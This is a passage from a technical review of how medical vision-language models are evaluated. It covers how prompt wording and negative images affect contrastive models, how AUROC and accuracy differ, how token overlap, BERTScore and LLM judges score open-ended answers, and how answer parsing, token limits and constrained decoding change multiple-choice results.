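| CLIP | General images | 0.515 | 0.563 | 0.547 | 0.567 |
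| EyeCLIP | Eye images | 0.511 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.504 |

FLAIR and RET-CLIP are the top two with every wording, but the ranking of the other models changes much more. MedSigLIP is third with the original texts and last with all three alternatives. Changing the wording can shrink RET-CLIP's lead over the general model CLIP from 0.174 to 0.005. The finding statement is the best of the four wordings for FLAIR and the worst for RET-CLIP, so an evaluation with only one wording would favour one of these two models.

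In the tuberculosis study, Akhtar and colleagues compared four contrastive models on 12,200 X-rays from four datasets, using five sets of texts, and found that the ranking of the models depended on the wording. On the validation images of one dataset, TBX11K, the chest X-ray model CheXficient came first with an AUROC of 0.835 when the positive text was "chest radiograph findings are compatible with pulmonary tuberculosis", but last with 0.622 when it was "pulmonary tuberculosis is present on this chest radiograph". A radiologist would treat these as nearly the same statement. Across three datasets, switching from the main set of texts to an alternative changed AUROC by more than chance would explain in 21 of 48 comparisons.

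Wording still affected the size of the scores far more than the ranking. Akhtar and colleagues divided the variation in their results among model, dataset, wording and combinations of these. Wording, alone or in combination, accounted for about 7% of the variation in AUROC and about 53% of the variation in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0). The 7% may understate the effect on good models, because one of the four models tested, the general model OpenCLIP, was so much weaker than the others that differences between models dominate the total variation.

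Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in 2024 with three chest X-ray models that newer ones have since surpassed. They used GPT-4o to write descriptions of 15 diseases in six styles, from the name alone to a paragraph of medical prose. For the 14 diseases included in the models' training, AUROC fell by an average of 10.17% when the style differed from the one each model normally used. KAD, a model trained on disease names, averaged 0.780 with names and dropped 11% to 13% with the other styles. BioViL's AUROC hardly changed, but it averaged only 0.588, which left little room for it to fall.

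The 10.17% average is doubtful because the detailed results for one dataset list identical AUROCs for six diseases with MedKLIP and four with BioViL, in every style. This looks like a copying error. KAD's results have no such repeats and still show a clear drop.

These drops may occur because the texts differ from those the model saw in training. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) supports this explanation. Its CT models, trained on full radiology reports, did substantially worse with short prompts than with report-like ones until the researchers added a training step to fix the problem.

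### The choice of negative images and cut-off

AUROC depends heavily on what the negative images show, though not on how many there are. Akhtar and colleagues tested four models on the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays, first against X-rays from 800 healthy people and then against X-rays from 800 people with other illnesses. MedSigLIP's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.647, and the other three models also did worse. On another dataset, CheXficient reached 0.945 against X-rays with no findings but only 0.466 against pneumonia and 0.372 against lung tumours, even though it was trained partly on that dataset. The scores may partly measure whether a lung looks abnormal, whatever the disease.

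A cut-off chosen on one dataset also tends to fail on others. For each model, Akhtar and colleagues found the cut-off that detected 95% of tuberculosis cases in TBX11K's training images. It was 0.018 for BiomedCLIP, 0.033 for CheXficient, 0.226 for MedSigLIP and 0.607 for OpenCLIP, so the usual 0.5 means something different for each model. When they applied these cut-offs to four other sets of images, sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in only four of 16 cases, and in two of those OpenCLIP labelled almost every image as tuberculosis.

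### Why AUROC and accuracy cannot be set side by side

Researchers often report AUROC for contrastive models, which produce scores, and accuracy for generative models, which produce text. The two measures are not directly comparable, although both run from 0 to 1. An AUROC of 0.80 means that the positive image gets the higher score in 80% of pairs of one positive and one negative image, while an accuracy of 0.80 means that 80% of images get the right label at one cut-off.

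Comparing one model's AUROC with another's accuracy can be misleading. In Restrepo and colleagues' results on referable diabetic retinopathy, contrastive models made for eye images had an average AUROC of 0.672, and general-purpose generative models had an average accuracy of 0.517. Compared directly, these figures put the contrastive models about 15 points ahead. When both groups are measured by AUROC, the contrastive models lead by only 0.021, and when both are measured by accuracy, they are almost 8 points behind.

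A fair comparison of contrastive and generative models uses the same measure for both. If the evaluator can see the generative model's token probabilities, AUROC can be computed for both. If only the text is available, every "yes" has the same score, as does every "no", so the generative model's AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity has an AUROC of 0.70. This figure should be compared with the contrastive model's balanced accuracy, at a cut-off that the evaluator fixed before seeing the test labels.

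## How an answer to a visual question is marked correct

Yes/no and multiple-choice answers are easy to mark once the evaluator has found them in the model's reply, because the evaluator only has to check whether the word or option letter matches the reference. Open-ended questions need a rule for deciding when an answer worded differently from the reference has the same meaning.

Papers also differ in which questions they count as open-ended. SLAKE labels "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?" as closed-ended, but *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) counts only yes/no questions as closed-ended. It therefore has 355 closed-ended questions in SLAKE's English test set, while *LLaVA-Med* has 416. The two papers mark the other 61 questions by different rules.

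### Exact match, token recall and token F1

Suppose a question asks where the opacity on a chest X-ray is, and the reference answer is "right upper lobe". Exact match gives a point only for those three words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

The other two rules count shared tokens, which here are whole words. If the answer has a words, the reference has r words and they share m words, then:

precision = m / a

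recall = m / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (a + r)

The sentence "The opacity lies in the right upper lobe" has eight words, three of which match the reference answer, "right upper lobe". Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 3/3 and its F1 is 6/11, or 0.55. The wrong answer "left upper lobe" shares two of its three words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

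| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right upper lobe | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The opacity lies in the right upper lobe | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| RUL (radiologists' abbreviation) | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| left upper lobe | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| left or right upper lobe | No, it doesn't choose a side | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Exact match marks both wrong answers here as incorrect, along with two of the three right ones. F1 scores both wrong answers higher than the correct sentence. Some programs also remove "the" and "a" during clean-up, which raises the sentence's F1 to 0.67, the same as for "left upper lobe".

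Recall rewards long answers because an extra word can raise it but never lower it. A model that listed every lobe of both lungs would get full marks on this question. F1 discourages this by putting the answer's length in the denominator, but it also penalises a model for answering in a full sentence.

### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces matching words with similar meanings. A language model turns each token of the two texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each reference token, the program finds the most similar answer token by cosine similarity, and recall is the average of these maxima. Precision is the same average taken over the answer's tokens:

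recall = (1/r) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(refᵢ, ansⱼ)

precision = (1/a) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(refᵢ, ansⱼ)

F1 combines the two as before. The similarities depend on the language model, but made-up values show the problem with short answers. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 0.98, "left" and "right" have 0.90, and the remaining words of the sentence have at most 0.80 with any reference word. The wrong answer "left upper lobe" then has an F1 of 0.95, while the correct sentence has at most 0.92. "Left" and "right" occur in almost the same contexts, so a model that learns from context tends to give them similar vectors, even though confusing them could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung.

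Raw BERTScores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so evaluators often rescale them as (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for unrelated texts. With b = 0.80, the two scores above become 0.77 and 0.60, which are further apart but in the same order.

BERTScore may rank models in much the same order as word overlap does. In *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on pathologists' questions about microscope images and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between BERTScore F1 and token F1, a measure of word overlap. With six models, that means the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right, since both measures penalise extra words.

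### The rules in the LLaVA-Med and MedGemma reports

*LLaVA-Med* scores open-ended questions by token recall, the percentage of reference words that appear in the reply, and closed-ended questions by accuracy. Without training on the test datasets, one 7B version has an average recall of 28.2 on VQA-RAD's open-ended questions, 39.2 on SLAKE's and 12.3 on PathVQA's. A recall of 28.2 doesn't mean that the model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly. The version's reported overall average of 41.2 is the mean of these three recalls and three accuracies.

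The earlier methods in the same results table chose from a list of all the answers in the training set, which turns an open-ended question into classification. *LLaVA-Med* warns that this approach may overstate how well those methods generalise, because almost every test answer in these datasets is also in the training set.

The *MedGemma Technical Report* evaluates answers on VQA-RAD and SLAKE by token F1, averaged over open-ended and closed-ended questions together. It also reports accuracy on closed-ended questions for both datasets, and token recall on open-ended questions for SLAKE.

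| Model | SLAKE, accuracy on closed-ended | SLAKE, recall on open-ended | SLAKE, F1 on all questions | VQA-RAD, accuracy on closed-ended | VQA-RAD, F1 on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 87.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 69.1 | 49.9 |
| o3 | 76.3 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 71.9 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 71.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.9 | 42.2 | 54.6 | 70.2 | 53.6 |

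On SLAKE, o3 has the highest F1 and recall of the three general models but the lowest closed-ended accuracy. MedGemma leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 points on closed-ended questions and 23 points on open-ended ones. Some of the open-ended gap may come from wording. MedGemma's training data included captions that its developers generated from SLAKE's questions and answers for 450 images, the size of SLAKE's training split, so the model could have learned the dataset's vocabulary. Gemini might name the same finding in other words and lose marks. The VQA-RAD results don't support this explanation, because MedGemma trained on 1,391 of that dataset's question-answer pairs and still has the lowest F1 of the four models.

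### What an LLM judge receives and how its prompt defines a match

An LLM judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but no image. Accuracy is the share of answers it accepts. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark that uses Llama 3.3 70B as its judge, gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that the same diagnosis or finding can be phrased in several ways.

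The judge's prompt determines how close the model's answer must be to the reference. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about CT and MRI images, uses Mistral Large 2.1 as the judge, with the prompt from MedEvalKit, Lingshu's evaluation toolkit. Under this prompt, an answer is correct if it has a similar meaning to the reference or is "another interpretation of the standard answer". The judge is instructed to give a brief explanation before its verdict. In the prompt's worked example, the answer "right frontal lobe" is marked correct when the reference is "right".

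Byun and colleagues ask whether the two answers are "semantically equivalent" and allow only "yes" or "no" in reply. Under a literal reading of this prompt, "right frontal lobe" would not match "right", because the longer answer adds a claim.

Accepting answers that are more specific than the reference is risky when the judge has no image. If the lesion is in the right parietal lobe, "right frontal lobe" is wrong, but the judge can't detect the error from a reference that doesn't name the lobe. If such answers are rejected, however, a model may lose marks for being more precise than the reference.

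With either prompt, a competent judge should accept "RUL" and the full sentence in the lung example, and reject "left upper lobe". Neither prompt has a rule for "left or right upper lobe", so the verdict on that answer depends on the judge.

Some judges give grades instead. *LoMeVQA* (2026), a benchmark about how findings change between scans, has the judge grade answers from 0 to 10 and heavily penalise any that reverse the trend, such as "improved" for "worsened". In an early test of LLaVA-Med as a chatbot, GPT-4 used the image's caption to grade the model's replies and its own from 1 to 10, and the paper reported the ratio of the two grades. LLaVA-Med's score of 50.2% is therefore relative to GPT-4's replies, which GPT-4 may have favoured. Neither the LoMeVQA grade nor this ratio is a percentage of correct answers.

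### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, researchers ask people to mark a sample of the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching verdicts, but two markers who both reject nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker labels an answer "correct". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

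Butsanets and colleagues had two reviewers independently mark 380 open-ended answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge had decided. They describe the sample as balanced across ten models and across the judge's two verdicts. They report 90.6% agreement between the judge and the reviewers, and a kappa of 0.72.

| Reviewer | Agreement on anatomy | Agreement on pathology | Cohen's kappa |
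|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.20% | 81.05% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 93.98% | 77.27% | 0.71 |

The overall figure of 90.6% looks too high. If the judge accepted half the sample, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to 86% agreement. The four percentages in the table average only 87%. The overall figure may be higher because anatomy questions, which are easier to mark, counted for more in it.

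The lower agreement on pathology matters more because most models score under 20% on this benchmark's open-ended pathology questions, so a few wrong verdicts can change a score considerably. Some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers rather than the judge. They chose "don't know" for about 6% of answers, which Butsanets and colleagues counted as incorrect, and the paper doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed.

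Byun and colleagues compared three judges on the same 500 answers. They chose Qwen3-4B for their study because they judged that it needs little computing power and has strong medical knowledge for its size. It agreed with Qwen3-30B on 94.8% of answers and with GPT-5 on 92.2%. An expert then marked 125 of the answers: all 35 that every judge accepted, all 55 on which the judges disagreed, and 35 of the 410 that every judge rejected. In the table, precision is the share of answers accepted by the judge that the expert marked correct, and recall is the share of answers marked correct by the expert that the judge accepted.

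| Judge | Accepted out of 500 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 (12.8%) | 0.906 | 0.753 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86 (17.2%) | 0.860 | 0.961 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5 | 45 (9.0%) | 0.956 | 0.558 | 0.705 |

Measured accuracy would be almost twice as high with Qwen3-30B as the judge as with GPT-5, even though agreement between the judges is above 92%. Most of that agreement comes from the 410 answers that all three judges rejected. GPT-5 was often too strict, for example when it rejected "no disease" where the reference was "none". It was the only judge to reject 27 of the answers, and the expert accepted 23 of those.

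Qwen3-30B has the highest F1, but Byun and colleagues put precision ahead of recall in comparing the judges with the expert, because wrongly accepting an answer inflates accuracy, while wrongly rejecting one only makes the result more conservative. The expert marked 77 answers as correct, so the true accuracy on the 500 was at least 15.4%, and Qwen3-4B's 12.8% is too low. Qwen3-30B's 17.2% may be closer to the truth or slightly too high, depending on how many of the 375 answers the expert didn't grade are correct.

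These 125 answers over-represent difficult cases, so the judge's error rates in this sample don't apply to all 500 answers. Qwen3-4B wrongly accepted 6 of the 48 sampled answers that the expert considered incorrect, a false-positive rate of 12.5%. But the expert graded every answer that Qwen3-4B accepted, so those 6 are the only false positives in the full set, about 1.4% of its incorrect answers.

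### How the judge's errors change measured accuracy

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects (its specificity). The expected measured accuracy is:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts the correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the incorrect answers that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones.

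| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge overstates the accuracy of models whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for models above 75%. At 75%, its two kinds of error cancel. Measured differences in accuracy between models are 60% of their true size, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.6.

False positives matter most when accuracy is low, as on difficult open-ended questions. If a model's true accuracy is 10% and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers, these errors alone add 4.5 percentage points to the reported accuracy. The effect of false negatives grows with accuracy, because there are more correct answers to reject.

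An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In practice the rates are estimated from a sample of answers that people have marked, which adds uncertainty. With the judge above, a true accuracy of 50% and 100 marked answers of each kind, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, which is larger than many published differences between models. The interval stays about this wide however many test questions there are.

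### When a judge puts two models in the wrong order

If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for both models, the more accurate model has the higher expected score. The order can reverse when the error rates differ. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. If it also accepts 5% of A's wrong answers but 20% of B's, perhaps because B's are longer and more plausible, A scores 59% and B scores 61%.

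False negatives can also reverse the ranking of two models, which weakens the argument for putting precision first. For example, a judge might never accept an incorrect answer, but accept 95% of the correct answers from a model that writes in the dataset's style and only 75% from a model that paraphrases. If the models' true accuracies were 55% and 60%, their measured accuracies would be about 52% and 45%. Neither score overstates accuracy, but the better model appears to be 7 points worse.

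Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models. On text-only biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower and Gemma 4 31B scored it 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied, both judges gave Qwen a lead of about 4 points.

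Correcting the biology scores with one pair of error rates for both models made the comparison worse, leaving Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points. The correction assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, which was not true here. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave confidence intervals too wide to use. PPI++, which starts from people's marks for each model and refines them with the judge's verdicts, put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

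These judges were far less reliable than those in the medical VQA studies. For Gemma 3's biology answers, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, where 0 is no better than chance. It is roughly 0.7 for Byun and colleagues' Qwen3-4B. So a reversal this large is unlikely when a judge only compares a short answer with a reference. But many medical models score within a few points of each other, and a small difference in error rates could change their order.

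### Judges compared with word overlap

The most direct evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from text-only questions in Arabic. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) compares several models' scores from human markers with their scores from an LLM judge and from BERTScore. The correlation with the human scores is 0.978 for the judge and 0.802 for BERTScore. For model rankings, the correlations are 0.982 and 0.715. The judge is therefore much better than BERTScore at ranking models, but this doesn't show that its accuracy figures are right, because a judge that gave every model 10 points too many would still have a correlation of 1.

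Judges do less well when marking takes more than comparing two short texts. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) made exam questions open-ended, so an answer could differ from the reference and still be correct. The judge needed medical knowledge to mark such answers, and its kappa with medical experts was 0.649. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) checked its judge against one medical student and found lower agreement on PathVQA, where answers are longer and questions harder. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex tasks such as diagnosis. Physicians agreed with each other at only 0.57 to 0.73 on the complex tasks, so a judge could hardly agree with them much more closely.

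Judges can also favour answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for the judge's own writing, all of which earlier researchers found in general chatbot tests. Position doesn't matter when the judge marks one answer at a time. Self-preference could affect Byun and colleagues' results, because their judge and three of the eight models they tested are Qwen models. The studies described here provide only weak evidence of this bias. The Arabic comparison found no meaningful self-preference, and in Fiedler's biology test a Gemma judge underrated a Gemma model.

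Word overlap takes almost no compute, and anyone with the answers and the clean-up rules can reproduce the score exactly. But it doesn't distinguish a harmless rewording from a change of side, such as left to right, a serious fault when many reference answers are only one to three words long. A judge model is usually better for open-ended medical questions, provided people check a sample of each model's answers. Publishing the models' answers would let other researchers mark them again with a different rule or judge.

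## Reading the answer out of the model's text

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions in MR-Bench, a test built from hospital records for text-only models, partly because free-text scores depend heavily on the judge.

A multiple-choice score depends on how the evaluator finds the answer letter in the model's reply. Ren and colleagues cite differences in answer parsing as one reason published results are hard to compare.

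### The same reply under different parsers

Suppose a question asks what a chest X-ray most likely shows. The options are A) Pneumonia, B) Pleural effusion, C) Pneumothorax and D) Normal, and the correct answer is B. The model writes, "A) Pneumonia is unlikely. The answer is B." A person would see that the model rejected A and chose B, but parsing programs differ in which answer they extract.

| Method | What the program looks for | Answer found | Mark |
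|---|---|---|---|
| Strict template | "Answer:" followed by a letter | None | Depends on the rule for unparsed replies |
| Regular-expression cascade | The template, then any option letter standing alone | A | Wrong |
| Letter with bracket | "A)", "B)", "C)" or "D)" | A | Wrong |
| First option letter | The first A, B, C or D standing alone | A | Wrong |
| Last option letter | The last A, B, C or D standing alone | B | Right |
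| String similarity | The option whose text is most like the reply | A | Wrong |
| LLM extractor | The answer that a second language model finds in the reply | B, if it understands the reply as a person would | Right |
| Option probabilities | The most probable letter at the start of the reply | A | Wrong |
| Constrained decoding | The letter the model writes when it may write nothing else | A | Wrong |

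A regular expression is a search pattern, such as "the word Answer, a colon, then one letter from A to D". A cascade tries a strict pattern first and a looser one if the strict pattern finds nothing. Here the looser pattern stops at the first letter it finds. String similarity fails because the reply contains the word "Pneumonia" and no words from the other options, and the word "unlikely" doesn't affect the match. The last two methods ignore the written conclusion. If the model used greedy decoding, the reply's first token, "A", was the most probable of all tokens and therefore of the four letters.

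Taking the last letter works for this reply but fails for others, such as "The answer is B. I ruled out A." Some models state the answer and then explain it, while others reason first. To allow for this, an evaluator can score all of a model's replies by first letter and by last letter, then report the higher accuracy. This is fairer than using one rule for every model, but it uses the correct answers to choose the rule, so it can raise scores but not lower them.

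Reporting the higher accuracy from two answer-extraction rules inflates the result, but only slightly on a long test. If a model guesses among four options and the two rules pick unrelated letters, the higher accuracy averages about 27.4% on 100 questions and 25.8% on 1,000, instead of 25%. Marking a question correct when either letter is right would raise the same model's accuracy much more, to about 44%. It is safer to read a few dozen replies from each model and settle on a rule before looking at the correct answers.

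### Letters that are not answers

The cascade in the table follows the one that *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used for SpatialMed, a test of spatial reasoning about 3D CT scans. SpatialMed has 8,864 four-option questions about the position and size of organs and tumours, and 22,389 questions that ask for a volume. The multiple-choice prompt requires a reply in the exact form "Answer: A", without an explanation. If the program doesn't find this template, it searches for any option letter standing alone, in upper or lower case.

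A program that searches a reply for an option letter can mistake the article "a" for option A. The reply "There is a large mass in the left kidney" doesn't choose an option, but the program would record it as A. If A is the correct option for a quarter of the questions, a model that only gives such descriptions would score about 25% and appear to be guessing. A refusal such as "I am not a doctor" would also be recorded as A.

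Requiring a capital letter removes most of these errors, but a sentence that begins "A large mass is visible" can still be misread as answer A. Medical terms such as "hepatitis B", "vitamin D" and "B-cell lymphoma" also cause errors. In MR-Bench, whose questions have eight options and can have several correct answers, a stray letter would add a wrong option to the model's selection.

*CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) reduced the risk by writing options as "A)" instead of "A." and searching for a letter followed by a bracket, which rarely occurs mid-sentence. As the table shows, this still fails when a model repeats an option to reject it.

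### Parse rates on the 3D CT test

The parse rate is the share of replies from which the parser recovers an answer. Trinh and colleagues report it for nearly all of their 24 models. The table shows seven of these models, and its last column is the published accuracy divided by the parse rate.

| Model | Parse rate, multiple choice (%) | Published accuracy (%) | Accuracy on parsed replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
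| Qwen3-VL 4B | 100.00 | 50.59 | 50.6 |
| HealthGPT-XL32 | 98.03 | 62.44 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-Med | 91.42 | 56.68 | 62.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 50.25 | 28.08 | 55.9 |
| M3D | 34.89 | 21.92 | 62.8 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 18.60 | 6.14 | 33.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 15.97 | 1.66 | 10.4 |

The published accuracy counts an unparsed reply as wrong, so it can't be higher than the share of replies the program could parse. HuatuoGPT-Vision would have scored only 15.97% even if every answer the program found had been correct, while random guessing in the right format gives 25%. Its below-chance score therefore mainly measures whether it followed the answer format. The same applies to MedVLM-R1, a small medical model trained by reinforcement learning.

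Trinh and colleagues nevertheless attribute both models' low scores to a poor understanding of space in medical images, although they warn in their appendix that low parse rates confound comparisons of accuracy. The evidence doesn't support their explanation. A model with no spatial understanding should still be right about a quarter of the time by guessing. About 33% of MedVLM-R1's parsed answers were correct, which is above that rate. HuatuoGPT-Vision's 10.4% is well below it, which looks more like a parsing fault, such as the program picking up letters that weren't the model's answers.

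It is also odd that the program couldn't parse so many replies, because it accepts any lone "a", and almost every English description longer than a sentence or two contains one. If the program worked as described, about five in six of HuatuoGPT-Vision's replies were probably very short, empty or not in English. The model may have written the text of an option, such as "left kidney", without its letter. In *PathOPEN*, Naeem and colleagues accepted either a letter or matching option text, which would recover such replies. A few examples of the unparsed replies would show what went wrong.

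The last column of the table is not a fair ranking either, because M3D's figure covers a different mix of questions from the other models' figures. In that column M3D, which takes whole 3D scans, appears almost as good as HealthGPT-XL32, the model with the highest published accuracy. M3D's published accuracy was 0.12% on questions about direction and 33.22% on questions about volume, so probably very few of its parsed replies are to questions about direction.

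For questions that ask for a volume, the parser needs a number followed directly by "cm³", so it would miss "12.5 mL", which is the same volume. For these questions, Trinh and colleagues leave unparsed replies out of the score instead of counting them as wrong. Qwen3.5 9B scores 30.89 out of 100, not far behind Qwen3-VL 4B at 34.14, but its score covers only 13.40% of its replies, while Qwen3-VL 4B's covers all of them. Counting unparsed replies as zero would reduce Qwen3.5's score to about 4. MedMoE, another medical model, has a volume score of 16.45 and a parse rate of 0%, which is impossible under this rule.

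### Using a language model to find the answer

In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how many answers a better parser can recover. Their test has three tasks: locating structures with a box, measuring tumours, and measuring angles and distances. The first parser accepted only numbers placed between a pair of answer tags. It failed on 21.0% of the replies about angles and distances, and most of the replies it rejected across the three tasks contained a complete answer in another form.

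Gemma 4 31B then read every reply. It received only the text, without the image or the correct measurement, and had to quote the sentence that stated the answer. A program checked that the quoted sentence occurred in the reply, extracted the numbers from the reply, and accepted them only if they matched the numbers Gemma had reported. Answers that the first parser had already found stayed unchanged.

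| Model | Parse rate on angles and distances, tags only (%) | With the LLM parser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9.2 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 46.3 | 99.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.8 | 88.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.2 | 74.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 44.0 | 68.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 34B | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Lingshu 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All 18 models | 79.0 | 93.9 |

With the first parser, Lingshu's parse rate was almost eleven times Qwen2.5-VL's, and with the second the two rates were practically equal. The second parser also raised the overall parse rate on the other tasks, from 92.2% to 98.6% for boxes and from 81.7% to 94.5% for tumour size. About a third of MedGemma 27B's replies on angles and distances still had no usable answer, so missing tags were not its only problem.

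The checks prevent the LLM parser from inventing a number, but not from quoting the wrong sentence. This matters because the prompt asks models to work through coordinates and formulas, so a reply may contain several plausible numbers.

Qwen2.5-VL 32B was still inaccurate after its missed answers were recovered, with only 6.3% of its distances and 1.0% of its angles within 10% of the correct value. The first parser would also have given it a poor result, but because the parser failed to read its answers.

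With a simple answer format, far fewer responses need an LLM extractor. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLMs on 1,680 multiple-choice questions and asked for the chosen letter in square brackets. A regular expression failed to find the answer in at most 4.8% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B extracted the answers from those. In a manual check of 130 of Llama's extractions, 95% were correct. Llama's errors should therefore affect at most about 0.24% of cases, or about four questions. The models' accuracies ranged from 33.9% to 47.0%, so errors this small hardly matter.

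An extractor also needs a "no answer" option. Without one, it has to turn a refusal or a vague description into a letter. If it sees the question as well as the reply, it may answer the question from its own medical knowledge. String similarity also assigns a letter to these replies when the program must always choose the closest option, as in the fallback Xu and colleagues use to evaluate Lingshu.

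Patrício and colleagues search each reply for an answer with a regular expression, then with a small language model, and label the reply "unknown" if neither finds one. They report the percentage of unknowns next to each model's accuracy. SkinGPT-4, a model for skin images, often described the image without answering the question. LLaVA-Med also had trouble giving valid answers, especially when the prompt contained more than one worked example.

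### Replies that stop before the answer

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may write. A model that reasons before answering can reach the limit before it gets to the answer, in which case no parser can recover the model's answer.

Naeem and colleagues set this limit on reply length according to how each model answers. They allowed 16 tokens for models that reply with only an answer, 96 for LLaVA-Med and another model, which both begin with a short preamble, and 256 for Patho-R1, a pathology model that writes out its reasoning. They chose 256 by testing Patho-R1 on 20 multiple-choice questions.

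| Token limit | Replies parsed | Highest possible accuracy if unparsed replies count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| 256 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 512 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 768 | 17 of 20 | 85% |

A limit of 16 tokens would have lowered Patho-R1's score by up to 25 percentage points. Some of the 12 replies parsed at that limit may be misleading, because the parser could have picked up an option that the model mentioned while still reasoning. The three replies that remain unparsed at 768 tokens probably failed for a reason other than the limit. With only 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the final parse rate runs from about 64% to 95%, so the experiment is good enough for choosing a limit but gives little information about how often Patho-R1's replies would fail to parse on a full test.

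Giving every model the same token limit favours models that answer briefly. Trinh and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for all models, which is plenty for a letter, but some reasoning models write more than that before they answer. The limit may explain some of the low parse rates in their results, though probably not GLM-4.1V's, because that model's parse rate was 99.99% on the volume questions.

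### Option probabilities and constrained decoding

An evaluator who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't need to parse any text. The evaluation program gives the model the question, compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

Constrained decoding lets the model write, but only permitted answers. Before the model outputs a token, the program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. For an option letter x, the new probability is:

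P(x) = p(x) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

If the answer is a single letter and the model uses greedy decoding, reading the answer from the text gives the same result as comparing the option probabilities. The parse rate is always 100%.

However, the answer may not be what the model would have written without constraints. Suppose the probabilities for the first token are 0.80 for "The", 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B, and 0.005 each for C and D. Unconstrained, the model starts with "The" and may continue "answer is B". Restricting it to the four letters raises the probability of A from 0.06 to 0.60, so it outputs A. The four letters had a combined probability of only 0.10 before the restriction, so the program has chosen among replies that the model was unlikely to give.

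Patrício and colleagues decided against option probabilities because earlier research found that the most probable first token did not match the written answer. Ren and colleagues add that tests based on token probabilities may disadvantage models not trained for such outputs. The mismatch is likely to be worst for models that reason before they answer, because the program takes a letter before the model has done any reasoning.

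A better version lets the model reason freely, adds the words "The answer is" to its text, and restricts only the next token, so the letter can depend on the reasoning. Fazla and colleagues provide some evidence that probabilities are informative at this later point. They compared the probability of the letter chosen in the model's written reply with seven other measures of the model's confidence. For 11 of the 12 models, this probability was among the best measures for telling right answers from wrong ones. It was still a weak guide, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.72.

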